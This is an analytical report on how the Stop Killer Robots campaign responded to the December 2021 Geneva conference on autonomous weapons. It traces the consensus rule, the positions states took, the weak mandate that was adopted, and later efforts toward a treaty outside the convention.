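# Stop Killer Robots' response to the December 2021 Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

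## The convention, the campaign and the talks up to December 2021

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014 governments have discussed these weapons mainly in Geneva, in meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. The campaign wanted the convention's Sixth Review Conference, which met from 13 to 17 December 2021, to open treaty negotiations. The conference agreed only to further discussion, and the campaign responded that governments should now negotiate elsewhere. Much of the difficulty came from a preparatory meeting of government experts, which had ended on 8 December without recommending what to do next.

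### How the convention makes rules

The convention covers weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or that harm civilians indiscriminately. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, it consists of a framework treaty with general provisions and five protocols that contain the prohibitions. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. Human Rights Watch (2021), an advocacy group and co-founder of the campaign, wrote that states disagreed at the time over whether existing law already prohibited such lasers, but adopted the protocol anyway to make the law clear.

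Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) sets out how to add a protocol. Any member state may propose one. If a majority of the members, and at least eighteen, agree, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference. A review conference can also take up the proposal. The conference may then adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". The protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it.

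The consensus rule comes from the phrase "same manner". States adopted the convention by consensus, so a new protocol needs consensus too, as the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out. Neither the treaty nor the rules of procedure use the word. Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers all decisions back to Article 8. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) cites a 2005 UN legal opinion that defines consensus as "the absence of objection". In practice, a single delegation's objection stops a proposal. Delegations apply the same practice to lesser matters, such as the text of a report, the number of meeting days or a working group's mandate.

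It is less certain whether the law strictly requires this. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, a paper from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, reports that the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose a different voting procedure. IFSH treats such a switch as a procedural decision for which a majority of members forms a quorum. But a quorum is only the number of states that must be present, which leaves open how many must agree. Governments that benefit from consensus could be expected to insist on it for that decision too.

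Because protocols are optional, a government that dislikes a draft could let it pass and stay out. Consensus also lets it stop the other members from adopting the draft under the convention at all. Davis and Maletta, in *Multilateral regulation of inhumane weapons and other conventional weapons of humanitarian concern*, counted 125 member states at the end of 2021 and observed that a small number of them had repeatedly vetoed or stalled stronger rules. Groups of states eventually concluded treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) outside the convention. But consensus also gives militarily powerful states more reason to take part, because nobody can outvote them, and the convention's preamble stresses the desirability of universal membership, "especially the militarily significant States".

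### The campaign and its demand

UNA-UK's *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern* gives some idea of the campaign's reach in 2021. UNA-UK, which hosts the campaign's British chapter, had worked on the issue since 2013, when the convention's members first agreed to discuss it. The campaign's petition with Amnesty International had gathered more than 17,000 signatures, a modest total for a worldwide appeal. The petition mattered less in Geneva than the campaign's allies, the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), who both wanted new law.

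Acheson (2021), in *Good faith and ambition need apply*, an editorial for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, set out what the campaign was asking for as the December talks began. It wanted a legally binding instrument with these elements:

- a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot use with such control, and on any that would target human beings;
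- positive obligations, meaning duties to take certain steps, so that people keep meaningful control over all the systems that remain legal.

This structure, which diplomats call the two-tier approach, prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In its 2021 briefing, Human Rights Watch wanted the treaty to cover every system in which the processing of sensor data, rather than a person, determines the target.

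The legal argument rests on international humanitarian law, or the laws of war, which requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. A soldier in uniform who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target. Human Rights Watch argued that an attacker may have to interpret a gesture or a tone of voice to recognise this, and that weighing civilian harm against military gain requires human judgement that nobody can program in advance. The campaign also objected on moral grounds to what it called digital dehumanisation, the reduction of people to data points for a machine to act on.

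### From informal meetings to twenty days of talks

The convention's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which was open to all member states and began work in 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the group's output. The most durable result was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the members endorsed in 2019. They affirm, among other things, that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In the same year the group received a wider mandate to consider, clarify and possibly develop the "normative and operational framework", meaning the rules and practices that should apply to these weapons.

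The group's 2020 session formally ended only in April 2021 and produced a summary by its chairperson rather than an agreed substantive report. The 2021 sessions were supposed to achieve more. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists three: 3 to 13 August, 24 September to 1 October, and 2 to 8 December. They gave the group 20 meeting days, more than in any previous year, according to Bruun's chapter *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* in the 2022 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, worked from his own paper, which gathered governments' proposals and which he revised during the year.

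The summer session encouraged campaigners. Writing for the British organisation Article 36 in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Moyes (2021) said that the conversation had settled around a combination of prohibitions and regulations, whereas in earlier years delegations had often failed to address one another's points.

### What governments wanted

The most vocal supporters of a treaty were a new cross-regional alliance. It began in 2021 with six states (Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay) and by December had grown into the Group of 13, whose members included Argentina, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Palestine. Austria and Brazil also wanted binding rules, and Brazil usually spoke together with Chile and Mexico. The ICRC joined their call for binding rules in May 2021. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC argued that complying with humanitarian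 law requires value judgements that no one can delegate to a machine. Austria also argued that if governments disagree about what existing law permits, they should create legal certainty by writing down what is acceptable and what is not. Several of these states feared that targeting by algorithm would reproduce social bias.

The size of this camp depends on how one counts. UNA-UK counted 66 countries that had explicitly called for a binding instrument, plus New Zealand, which had done so recently. Even if all 67 had belonged to the convention, they would have been a narrow majority of its 125 members. The figure grows considerably if one adds whole blocs, such as the 55 members of the African Union or the Non-Aligned Movement, which speaks for more than 100 states. Some governments are hard to place. Bruun lists China among the supporters of a binding instrument, while Human Rights Watch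 found it unclear whether China considered existing law adequate. The campaign's claim that a majority wanted a treaty was therefore fair, though much of the margin came from joint statements rather than from individual governments.

The United States and some of its allies preferred non-binding measures. They warned against regulating too early and thought that clarifying existing law, together with good practice, would address the problem. The United States worked hard to promote a code of conduct. Portugal suggested a compendium of existing humanitarian law, modelled on a document about private military companies, and insisted that this would not rule out a later treaty. Opponents of a treaty welcomed the idea, which did not help it win over treaty supporters. The Philippines called it a "distraction", and Austria noted that academics and civil society had already done the work.

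In support of softer measures, France, Japan, Russia and the United States argued that humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines could improve compliance with it. The US delegation added that autonomous weapons might in some cases raise ethical standards, citing their accuracy and the protection they could give combatants.

The claim is plausible for some tasks. If a weapon can locate a radar station more precisely than a pilot can, it may well spare people living nearby. But software that can do this cannot necessarily tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, the kind of case Human Rights Watch had pressed. A treaty could therefore, in principle, allow the radar-seeking weapon and still prohibit autonomous attacks on people. The ICRC proposed roughly these limits, but France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that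 they were legally workable. The campaign's moral objection is harder to settle with evidence, because it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

Russia went further than the United States and opposed new rules or norms of any kind, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, though it was willing to accept a manual or a compendium. India and the United States also considered existing law sufficient, so their position differed from Russia's partly in degree. The United States wanted the group to produce something new but voluntary, which Russia saw little need for.

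Despite this, support for the two-tier approach grew during 2021. Bruun saw agreement forming that rules should depend on how a force uses a weapon rather than on the weapon's level of autonomy, and that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The second point added little to the law, since such weapons are already prohibited in effect, as Boulanin observes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the chapter of the same name in the following yearbook. Proposals that would have added more, such as bans on "inherently unpredictable" systems or on those without meaningful human control, did not win general agreement.

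### The session of 2 to 8 December

The chair circulated a draft report on 22 November. It proposed that governments at the review conference record the progress of recent years in a political declaration, which carries no legal force, and give the expert group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". Acheson considered the call to negotiate an instrument the critical part of the draft, since it would let work on an agreement start in 2022.

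On 2 December India, Turkey and the United States immediately objected that the declaration was premature and too far-reaching. They wanted it to rest on language that everyone had already accepted, above all the guiding principles of 2019. Russia raised objections the next day. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that a declaration that merely repeated the principles would ignore everything the group had done since. Several delegations would accept a declaration only as a step towards something stronger.

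Delegations had been arguing over many of the disputed words since the summer. Most wanted the text to require "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States, among others, opposed the term. India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the name of the weapons, while the majority pointed out that using a non-lethal system can also break the law. Russia and the United States thought it too early to mention algorithmic bias in the recommendations. India found the chair's paper too prescriptive about states' legal reviews of new weapons, which it regarded as a national matter.

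The argument over the mandate was largely about the word "instrument". Brazil, Chile and Mexico, the African Group and the alliance that became the Group of 13 wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The chair's draft used the word but left the legal form open. The United States objected on 8 December that the word still suggested a preference for a treaty and prejudged the outcome. Russia rejected the proposal altogether and argued for a simple renewal of the 2019 mandate; India also favoured a renewal. The chair urged delegations to embrace "constructive ambiguity", but this had little chance of working because both supporters and opponents saw the word as an opening to a treaty.

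Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised drafts from 6 and 7 December and a final one from 8 December. By then delegations had agreed on only a few paragraphs, including one recording that the group had considered different proposals on how to reflect its deliberations and had reached no consensus. The chair moved the substantive sections, which he had intended as the basis for the declaration, into a chairperson's summary annexed to the report. He could do so without anyone's consent because the chair alone is responsible for such a summary, which therefore does not commit any government. It was the second such summary in a row, and Russia had submitted a working paper on their status.

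A recommendation on the future mandate, however, needed consensus, and no wording could satisfy both the states that wanted treaty negotiations and those that wanted to renew the old mandate. The group therefore made no recommendation on the mandate and left the question to the review conference.

Accounts differ on which states were to blame for the lack of progress. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) named the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia among a small group that had used the consensus rule to block progress. Human Rights Watch's *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference* named the same states, but with Israel in place of the United Kingdom. Boulanin attributed much of the failure to Russia and a handful of others, "India and Cuba in particular". Bruun reported that many delegations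 saw Russia's opposition as a significant obstacle.

There was no vote, so these lists cannot be checked against a roll call, and they do not all measure the same thing. Cuba opposed most of the draft text but was on record as supporting a binding instrument, so a state could help to block the report without opposing a treaty. Turkey criticised the declaration but appears on none of the lists. Russia and India appear on all three. The campaign had good grounds to include the United States, which had objected to both the declaration and the word "instrument", but its list does not show that the United States was offering a code of conduct while Russia refused any new norms.

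On the day the review conference opened, Moyes (2021), in *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations*, complained that under this version of consensus "anyone belligerent enough can veto". He expected the conference to give the expert group another mandate without real ambition. He wrote that most states would have rejected such a text the week before, but that after the group's failure the text's defenders could present it as a rescue.

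## What the conference decided and how the campaign answered

Moyes's forecast came true within the week. On 13 December, the opening day, Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty International handed their petition to the conference president, Ambassador Yann Hwang of France. The campaign had not lowered its demand after the expert group's failure. Acheson (2021) wrote in *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference* that governments must agree that week to negotiate a legally binding instrument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for "an ambitious plan".

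In their opening statements, many governments called for negotiations on a binding instrument. The Non-Aligned Movement spoke of an "urgent need" for one, and South Africa called for moving to "concrete negotiations" (Human Rights Watch, 2021). New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, warned in a recorded message against using consensus to prevent subjects from being discussed. The United States proposed that members spend the next two years on a code of conduct, but the idea won little support (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

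One of the conference's two main committees handled the drafting, and much of the bargaining was private, so the public record does not show who conceded what. The committee's chair presented a compromise on 16 December. *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) reports that nearly every delegation that spoke regretted the text's lack of ambition and said it would accept the text only in a spirit of flexibility. The conference adopted the mandate on 17 December.

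### What the mandate required

The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces the decision in full. Its core is one long sentence, in which these phrases matter most:

- **"consider proposals"**: Any government could table any idea, and the group had no duty to choose between them. In 2022 delegations duly discussed everything from a binding instrument to the option of no further legal measures.
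- **"elaborate, by consensus, possible measures"**: To elaborate a measure is to work out its details, which is more than discussing it. But the measures were only "possible", and any one government could stop the work. The word "measures" also avoided the quarrel over "instrument", since it covers a treaty and a voluntary code equally well.
- **"taking into account the example of existing protocols"**: This was the nearest the text came to a treaty, because the convention's protocols are binding. The next words, "and other options", removed any preference for one.
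- **"building upon the recommendations and conclusions"** of the expert group: The group had adopted these by consensus. The chairperson's summary of 2021, which recorded how far views had converged, was arguably not among them. Russia objected that week even to a mention of it.

The group was to meet for ten days in 2022, half as many as in 2021, though Bruun reports that most delegations preferred fifteen or twenty. The decision set no deadline. It mentioned consensus three times, for elaborating measures, adopting the group's report and choosing its chair, although the convention and its rules of procedure do not mention the practice.

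A negotiating mandate is worded quite differently. In 2016 the UN General Assembly convened a conference "to negotiate a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons". That wording commits the participants to producing a text and specifies its legal form and purpose. An equivalent for autonomous weapons would have told the expert group to negotiate a protocol that prohibits some systems and regulates the others, preferably by a set date. Klare (2022), in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, reported that experts thought the adopted wording gave no mandate for substantive work on a binding measure. That view is slightly too harsh, since the wording did not stop a delegation from tabling a draft protocol, although no one had to negotiate over it.

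Treaty supporters avoided the plain renewal of the 2019 mandate that Russia had wanted. The reference to existing protocols was new, and Bruun considers it something of an achievement that governments agreed on a text at all.

### The campaign's statement

Stop Killer Robots responded on the day the conference closed with a statement that has two versions. In the web version, *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails as a handful of states*, Isabelle Jones quoted the mandate and called it "ambiguous", "shockingly short" of what the world needed, and a "disgraceful representation" of the year's work. The press release, reproduced in UNA-UK's *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges*, leaves out the mandate's wording and adds the campaign's view that the situation echoed the conditions that had led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

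In both versions, the campaign blames "a minority of states including the US and Russia", which were already investing heavily in autonomous weapons and used the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". Both give the number of states in favour of a legal instrument as 68 and cite four governments as evidence of new political leadership. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, and New Zealand's Twyford had called for new international law, and the new governments of Norway and Germany had promised in their coalition agreements to "take action on this issue".

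Some of those commitments were stronger than others. Austria and New Zealand wanted new law, but a promise to take action could mean much less. Neither Norway nor Germany appears on the list of treaty supporters that Human Rights Watch published three days later.

The campaign was more cautious about what would happen next than some of its members and staff. It announced "new hope" for treaty negotiations in 2022 and called an external process "now likely" and apparently the only way to make substantive progress. It ended its press release more firmly, describing the stage as "now set" for such a process. Ben Donaldson of UNA-UK expected the majority to start work on a treaty in 2022. Clare Conboy, speaking for the campaign, told Reuters that she expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to begin negotiations outside the United Nations (Farge, *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate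 killer robots*). Donaldson also claimed that the convention had "nothing to show" for eight years of discussion. This overlooks the guiding principles of 2019, although they are not binding.

### How many states wanted a treaty

The campaign did not attach a list to its figure of 68, which is close to the 67 that UNA-UK had counted shortly before. Human Rights Watch named 40 countries and added that "dozens more" had endorsed the goal through regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement. The campaign and Human Rights Watch probably reached different figures because they treated group statements differently and asked different questions, but this cannot be confirmed without the campaign's list.

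Other counts from the same year show how much the total depends on which position is being counted. In August, Human Rights Watch (2021) found 31 countries that explicitly called for a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021) counted at least 20 individual states that argued for new law at the expert group's September session alone. The December list of 40 covers countries that wanted new law "to ban and restrict" the weapons. It includes China with the note "on use only", meaning that China did not want to prohibit their development.

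The list of 40 equals just under a third of the convention's membership. The campaign's count of 68 and UNA-UK's count of 67 would be narrow majorities at most, because some supporters were not members. Nigeria, for example, had signed the convention but not joined it. The campaign's phrase "the vast majority of states" is accurate only if one counts whole blocs. That method is flawed because it counts India, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, as a supporter of the treaty that Human Rights Watch accused it of blocking. The number of supporters has since grown, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) put it at 130 in August 2026.

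### Who blocked it

Everyone who assigned blame named the United States, and almost everyone named Russia. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* mentions only these two. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. A year later it listed the same countries as opponents of a binding protocol, but with the United Kingdom in place of India. Farge's sources said Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty. The Japan Times (2021) reported that "Japan, the United States and other countries" had blocked progress, and its opening account did not mention Russia.

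Most of these lists mix states that were unconvinced about regulation with states that stopped a text. Japan had warned against premature regulation, as Bruun records, but so had Australia, France and South Korea. Russia's conduct that week is better documented. Acheson reports that it objected in both main committees, even to references to cluster munitions and explosive weapons. The United States defended the compromise and the consensus practice behind it. The campaign had good reason to name both Russia and the United States, but its suggestion that they acted to protect their investments is an inference. Both governments had given humanitarian reasons in the expert group.

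Countries other than the developers of autonomous weapons also used the veto. About twenty countries wanted to review the convention's protocol on incendiary weapons, and Ireland proposed informal consultations, which Russia and Cuba blocked. Cuba was one of the 40 countries that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, Ireland complained that consensus had handed "the power of veto to a small number of states".

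Sixteen governments took up this complaint on the last day, in a joint statement that Switzerland read out. They said that repeating old discussions did no justice to the work already done, and that states should invoke consensus to protect their positions "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted". Bruun calls the joint statement rare and dates it to 8 December, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists it among the concluding remarks of 17 December.

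Only six of the signatories are on Human Rights Watch's list of 40: Austria, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The other ten were European: Belgium, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. By that count, these ten had not individually called for a treaty, yet they objected to how a few states had prevented one. The signatories' objection supports the campaign's complaint about procedure better than the campaign's own figure of 68 does, because it comes partly from governments with no fixed position in favour of a treaty.

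### Whether the conference failed

Formally, the conference did not fail. Its members adopted a final document, continued the expert group and condemned any use of incendiary weapons against civilians. A year later the General Assembly passed a resolution "welcoming the results" of the conference. Such wording is routine in diplomacy and is little evidence that states were satisfied. In the same resolution, the Assembly noted "with satisfaction" the adoption of the expert group's 2021 report, which recorded that the group had reached no consensus on its conclusions.

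The US delegation argued on 16 December that disappointment is not the same as failure. It said multilateralism means recognising differences and continuing to work until everyone can agree. Elisabeth Braw of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly suggested in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that holding the conversation at all may have been progress.

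Austria disagreed, saying that the logic of "something being better than nothing" was not convincing on such an urgent issue and that such a broad mandate carried a severe danger of prolonged discussion. Palestine said that delay favors developers by giving them time to keep working before any rules exist. Acheson added that the outcome was not a real compromise, because opponents of a treaty had given up far less than its supporters.

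The two sides judged the outcome against different alternatives. Ten days of meetings were a gain if governments would otherwise have stopped talking, but they could delay any governments that would otherwise have started negotiating elsewhere, because a government that hopes for progress in Geneva has a reason to wait. The conference plainly failed to deliver what the campaign and much of the membership had asked for. Whether it also did harm depended on what the disappointed governments did next.

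### The case for leaving

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought the outcome would help the campaign. In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, she argued that campaigners use the convention mainly to recruit friendly governments, because the diplomats who work on inhumane weapons meet there. She said a visible failure gives those governments a reason to act by themselves and stigmatizes the states that used the veto. She was surprised that the campaign had stayed through two failed review conferences, when the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had each left after one.

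Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made the fullest case in *An Agenda for Action*, published in November 2022. They compared three treaties that governments had negotiated after being disappointed by a forum that required consensus. The membership figures are from autumn 2022.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons |
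|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier setback | The convention's First Review Conference agreed on weak mine rules instead of a ban | The Third Review Conference (2006) did not commit to negotiations | The 2015 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus |
| Convener | Canada, with a core group of states | Norway, with a core group of states | UN General Assembly, with 123 votes in favour |
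| First conference to adoption | October 1996 to September 1997 | February 2007 to May 2008 | March to July 2017 |
| Voting rule on substance | Two-thirds; no vote necessary | Two-thirds; no vote necessary | Two-thirds; one vote against, one abstention |
| Members in 2022 | 164 | 110 | 68 |
| Powers outside | China, Russia, United States | China, Russia, United States | All nuclear-armed states |

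Another part of the explanation, besides the voting rule, is that governments had to accept the goal of the landmine and cluster munition talks before they could take a full part. Only states that had signed a declaration committing them to conclude a treaty by the end of 1997 could negotiate the final landmine text. Others could attend as observers. The participants could therefore discuss what the treaty should contain without reopening the question of whether to have one. The core group behind the cluster munition treaty also wrote the drafts itself, which avoided the UN habit of printing every rival wording in brackets.

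All UN members can take part in talks held through the General Assembly, so the resolution that launches the talks has to set the goal. Human Rights Watch and the clinic considered either route suitable but noted a drawback of the General Assembly route: in 2017 the closing negotiations took place in private, without campaigners or the ICRC. Klare also thought the General Assembly was a possible venue. He reported that Brazil, Chile and Mexico had said in a joint statement at the end of the conference that they were willing to consider another path.

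Some treaty supporters worried that leaving would look like bad faith towards a forum they had praised for years. Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied that the 2019 guiding principles call the convention "an appropriate framework", which does not make it the only one. They answered fears that a treaty made outside the UN would lack standing by citing the membership of the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The landmine treaty does have far more members than the convention, which had 126 in 2022, but the cluster munition treaty has fewer, so only the landmine comparison gives their argument much support.

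### Would such a treaty matter?

A treaty written by willing governments binds only those that join it, and the states closest to fielding autonomous weapons were the least willing to accept new law. Supporters of the convention see the participation of the major military powers as its main advantage.

The advantage is smaller than it seems. Protocols are optional, so Russia or the United States could also stay out of one. Human Rights Watch and the clinic argue that the powers' presence had so far produced no binding rules. They add that a separate process could still include weapon makers, since about two-thirds of the producers and users of cluster munitions took part in the talks on those weapons.

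Campaigners also argue that a treaty changes the conduct of states that never sign it. Carpenter wrote that the landmine and cluster munition treaties had "dramatically altered" the behaviour of non-members, and the two organisations reported that many countries outside the cluster munition treaty were phasing the weapons out. Some of the evidence is weaker. The lack of reported cluster munition use by members shows that members comply, not that the treaty influences other states. Carpenter suggested that the nuclear ban may have encouraged the five permanent members of the Security Council to declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985.

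The landmine model is also a doubtful fit for autonomous weapons. Carpenter cites the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who point out that people can object to these weapons on several grounds. One objection is that the weapons may kill civilians, another is that no machine should decide to kill a human being, and the two can lead to different treaties. Landmine campaigners had a recognisable object, photographs of amputees and a strong case that the harm outweighed the military usefulness. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, often without changing how the weapon looks, and it causes no characteristic injury. The claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians may also weaken as the technology improves. A government could give up landmines while losing only modest military capability, but one that expects future battles to depend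 on machine speed would take a larger risk if it renounced autonomous weapons while others kept them.

The two-tier approach partly addresses this. A duty to keep human control applies to how a force uses a weapon, so negotiators would not need to define a class of weapons. A government that accepted the duty could keep many autonomous systems, which makes joining easier. The campaign's moral objection would also still apply if the technology improved. The blinding laser ban is a precedent for acting early, but Carpenter notes that earlier bans of this kind had the backing of a great power and that this campaign did not. The precedents have since come under pressure, and the International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) is a guide to campaigning "in challenging times".

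In December 2021 the campaign's more immediate need was a government to host treaty talks. Canada's foreign minister had ended the 1996 Ottawa conference by inviting governments back the following year to sign a treaty. Norway had announced the cluster munition talks on the last day of the 2006 Review Conference. Carpenter wrote that the new campaign needed a state with the commitment and the money to do the same, and suggested New Zealand, Austria or Germany. None of the pledges in the campaign's statement amounted to an invitation. Carpenter was nevertheless certain that governments would not hold their next meeting about a killer robot treaty in Geneva, although the conference had already scheduled the expert group's next session there for 7 March.

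## Work outside the convention, 2022 to 2024

The expert group met in Geneva on 7 March 2022 as planned, eleven days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most delegations used the first day to condemn the invasion. Russia wanted to postpone the session, partly because sanctions had prevented some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow. Boulanin recounts that after two days of argument the chair, Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, continued the session as an informal meeting. The second session, from 25 to 29 July, was therefore the group's only real chance that year to agree on a text.

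### The July 2022 session

Governments submitted ten working papers. The United Kingdom, Russia and a group led by the United States started from the view that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, while the other contributors started from the view that it needs additions. Eleven states, including Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines, tabled a complete draft protocol. Boulanin found that the gap had narrowed, since even the United States accepted that its list of good practices did not rule out the two-tier approach.

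Damico's draft report contained prohibitions and regulations. On the last afternoon, less than an hour before the formal end of the session, he circulated a version without them. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*, Russia then refused any amendment, even to correct grammatical errors, and delegations accepted the text at ten in the evening. The conclusions in the United Nations report of the session only list the options delegations had discussed. The group recommended that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals. It also recognised that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons, which added little to existing law.

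The campaign called the convention "a failed forum" and said states that insisted on staying there were "complicit in the deadlock". In December 2021 it had blamed both the United States and Russia, but this time its account of the final day was only about Russia. Boulanin says Cuba and, to some extent, India also criticized most of the draft.

The campaign also concluded that progress under the convention was impossible, but this proved too strong. The expert group adopted a substantive report in 2023, and that November the convention's members gave it a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegations had been unable to agree on the word "instrument" in December 2021. But the group still had to decide by consensus, and the mandate only encouraged it to finish before the end of 2025 and report to the Seventh Review Conference. Varella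 and Acheson (2023) argued in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* that the caveats gave an illusion of moving closer to negotiations.

### Disputes over who could attend

On the last evening of the July session, Damico had to move the meeting to a room without interpreters or a live stream. Russia demanded that non-governmental organisations leave. *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022) lists eleven countries that defended their presence, including Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Damico let the organisations stay.

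According to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots*, Russia repeated its demand when the members' annual meeting that November also ran past its formal end, and this time the chair asked the campaigners to leave. Governments then agreed without them to hold ten meeting days in 2023, as Russia wanted, though others had asked for twenty.

In November 2023 the dispute took up the whole first day. Russia objected to observers taking part, who include UN agencies and the ICRC as well as campaigners, and argued that they should speak only in informal sessions. More than twenty delegations defended the established practice. No compromise satisfied Russia, so the members held the entire meeting informally. Observers had to leave on the last day, when governments discussed the draft report and the expert group's new mandate.

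Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia proposed detailed limits on civil society participation in November 2024. Each organisation would be allowed one statement, after governments had finished their discussions and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia argued that the rule on observers was vague and that some observers had made political statements in the past. Austria replied that delegations could already raise a point of order against such statements. The members again met informally, and campaigners were able to speak.

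Despite calling the forum a failure, the campaign continued to attend. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists a side event that Stop Killer Robots organised during the expert group's session in May 2023, and the campaign also made a statement at the November 2024 meeting. The campaign objected to the convention as a place to conclude a treaty, but it could still influence the content of the discussions there. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that negotiators elsewhere could build on the understanding that governments had reached in Geneva about what autonomous weapons are and how to regulate them.

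### The joint statement of October 2022

The first step in the General Assembly was a joint statement by 70 states, which Austria coordinated. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's disarmament director, read it out in the First Committee on 21 October 2022. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022) describes it as the largest cross-regional group statement in the UN discussions on the subject. The signatories included Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China, India, Israel or Russia. Brazil and South Africa, which had complained about the misuse of consensus in December 2021, did not sign either.

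In the 70 states' *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the governments made three main points:

- People must exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" over the use of weapons and remain accountable for it.
- Discussions had converged on prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the others.
- Governments should develop the rules further, "including through internationally agreed rules and limits".

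None of these points requires a treaty, since governments can also agree on rules and limits in a voluntary code. The signatories also asked the UN Secretary-General to urge progress "towards an outcome at the GGE", the expert group that the campaign had just given up on. Article 36, a member of the campaign, explained in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022) that the drafters had deliberately left open whether the outcome should be a legal instrument and whether the convention was the only way to reach it.

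This explains how Austria gained American support, and it limits what can be inferred from a signature. Boulanin wrote that the sponsors did not immediately intend to start a process outside the convention, but that such a process would require major military powers to be willing to develop specific norms. The campaign acknowledged that the signatories disagreed about what form an international response should take.

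### Belén as an example

The government of Costa Rica and the Costa Rican organisation FUNPADEM hosted the first regional conference on autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023, in La Ribera de Belén near San José. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reported 29 participating states from Latin America and the Caribbean, but 33 states issued the final text, the Belén Communiqué. Thirteen other countries sent observers, including Austria, Germany, New Zealand, Russia and the United States.

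The campaign held its own global meeting in San José from 20 to 22 February and invited Costa Rica's vice-minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, to the closing session. According to Kantack's *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength*, Costa Rica in turn let non-governmental organisations make statements and sit on panels at the government conference. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked governments in her presentation to open treaty negotiations, and cited her organisation's report on where they could do so.

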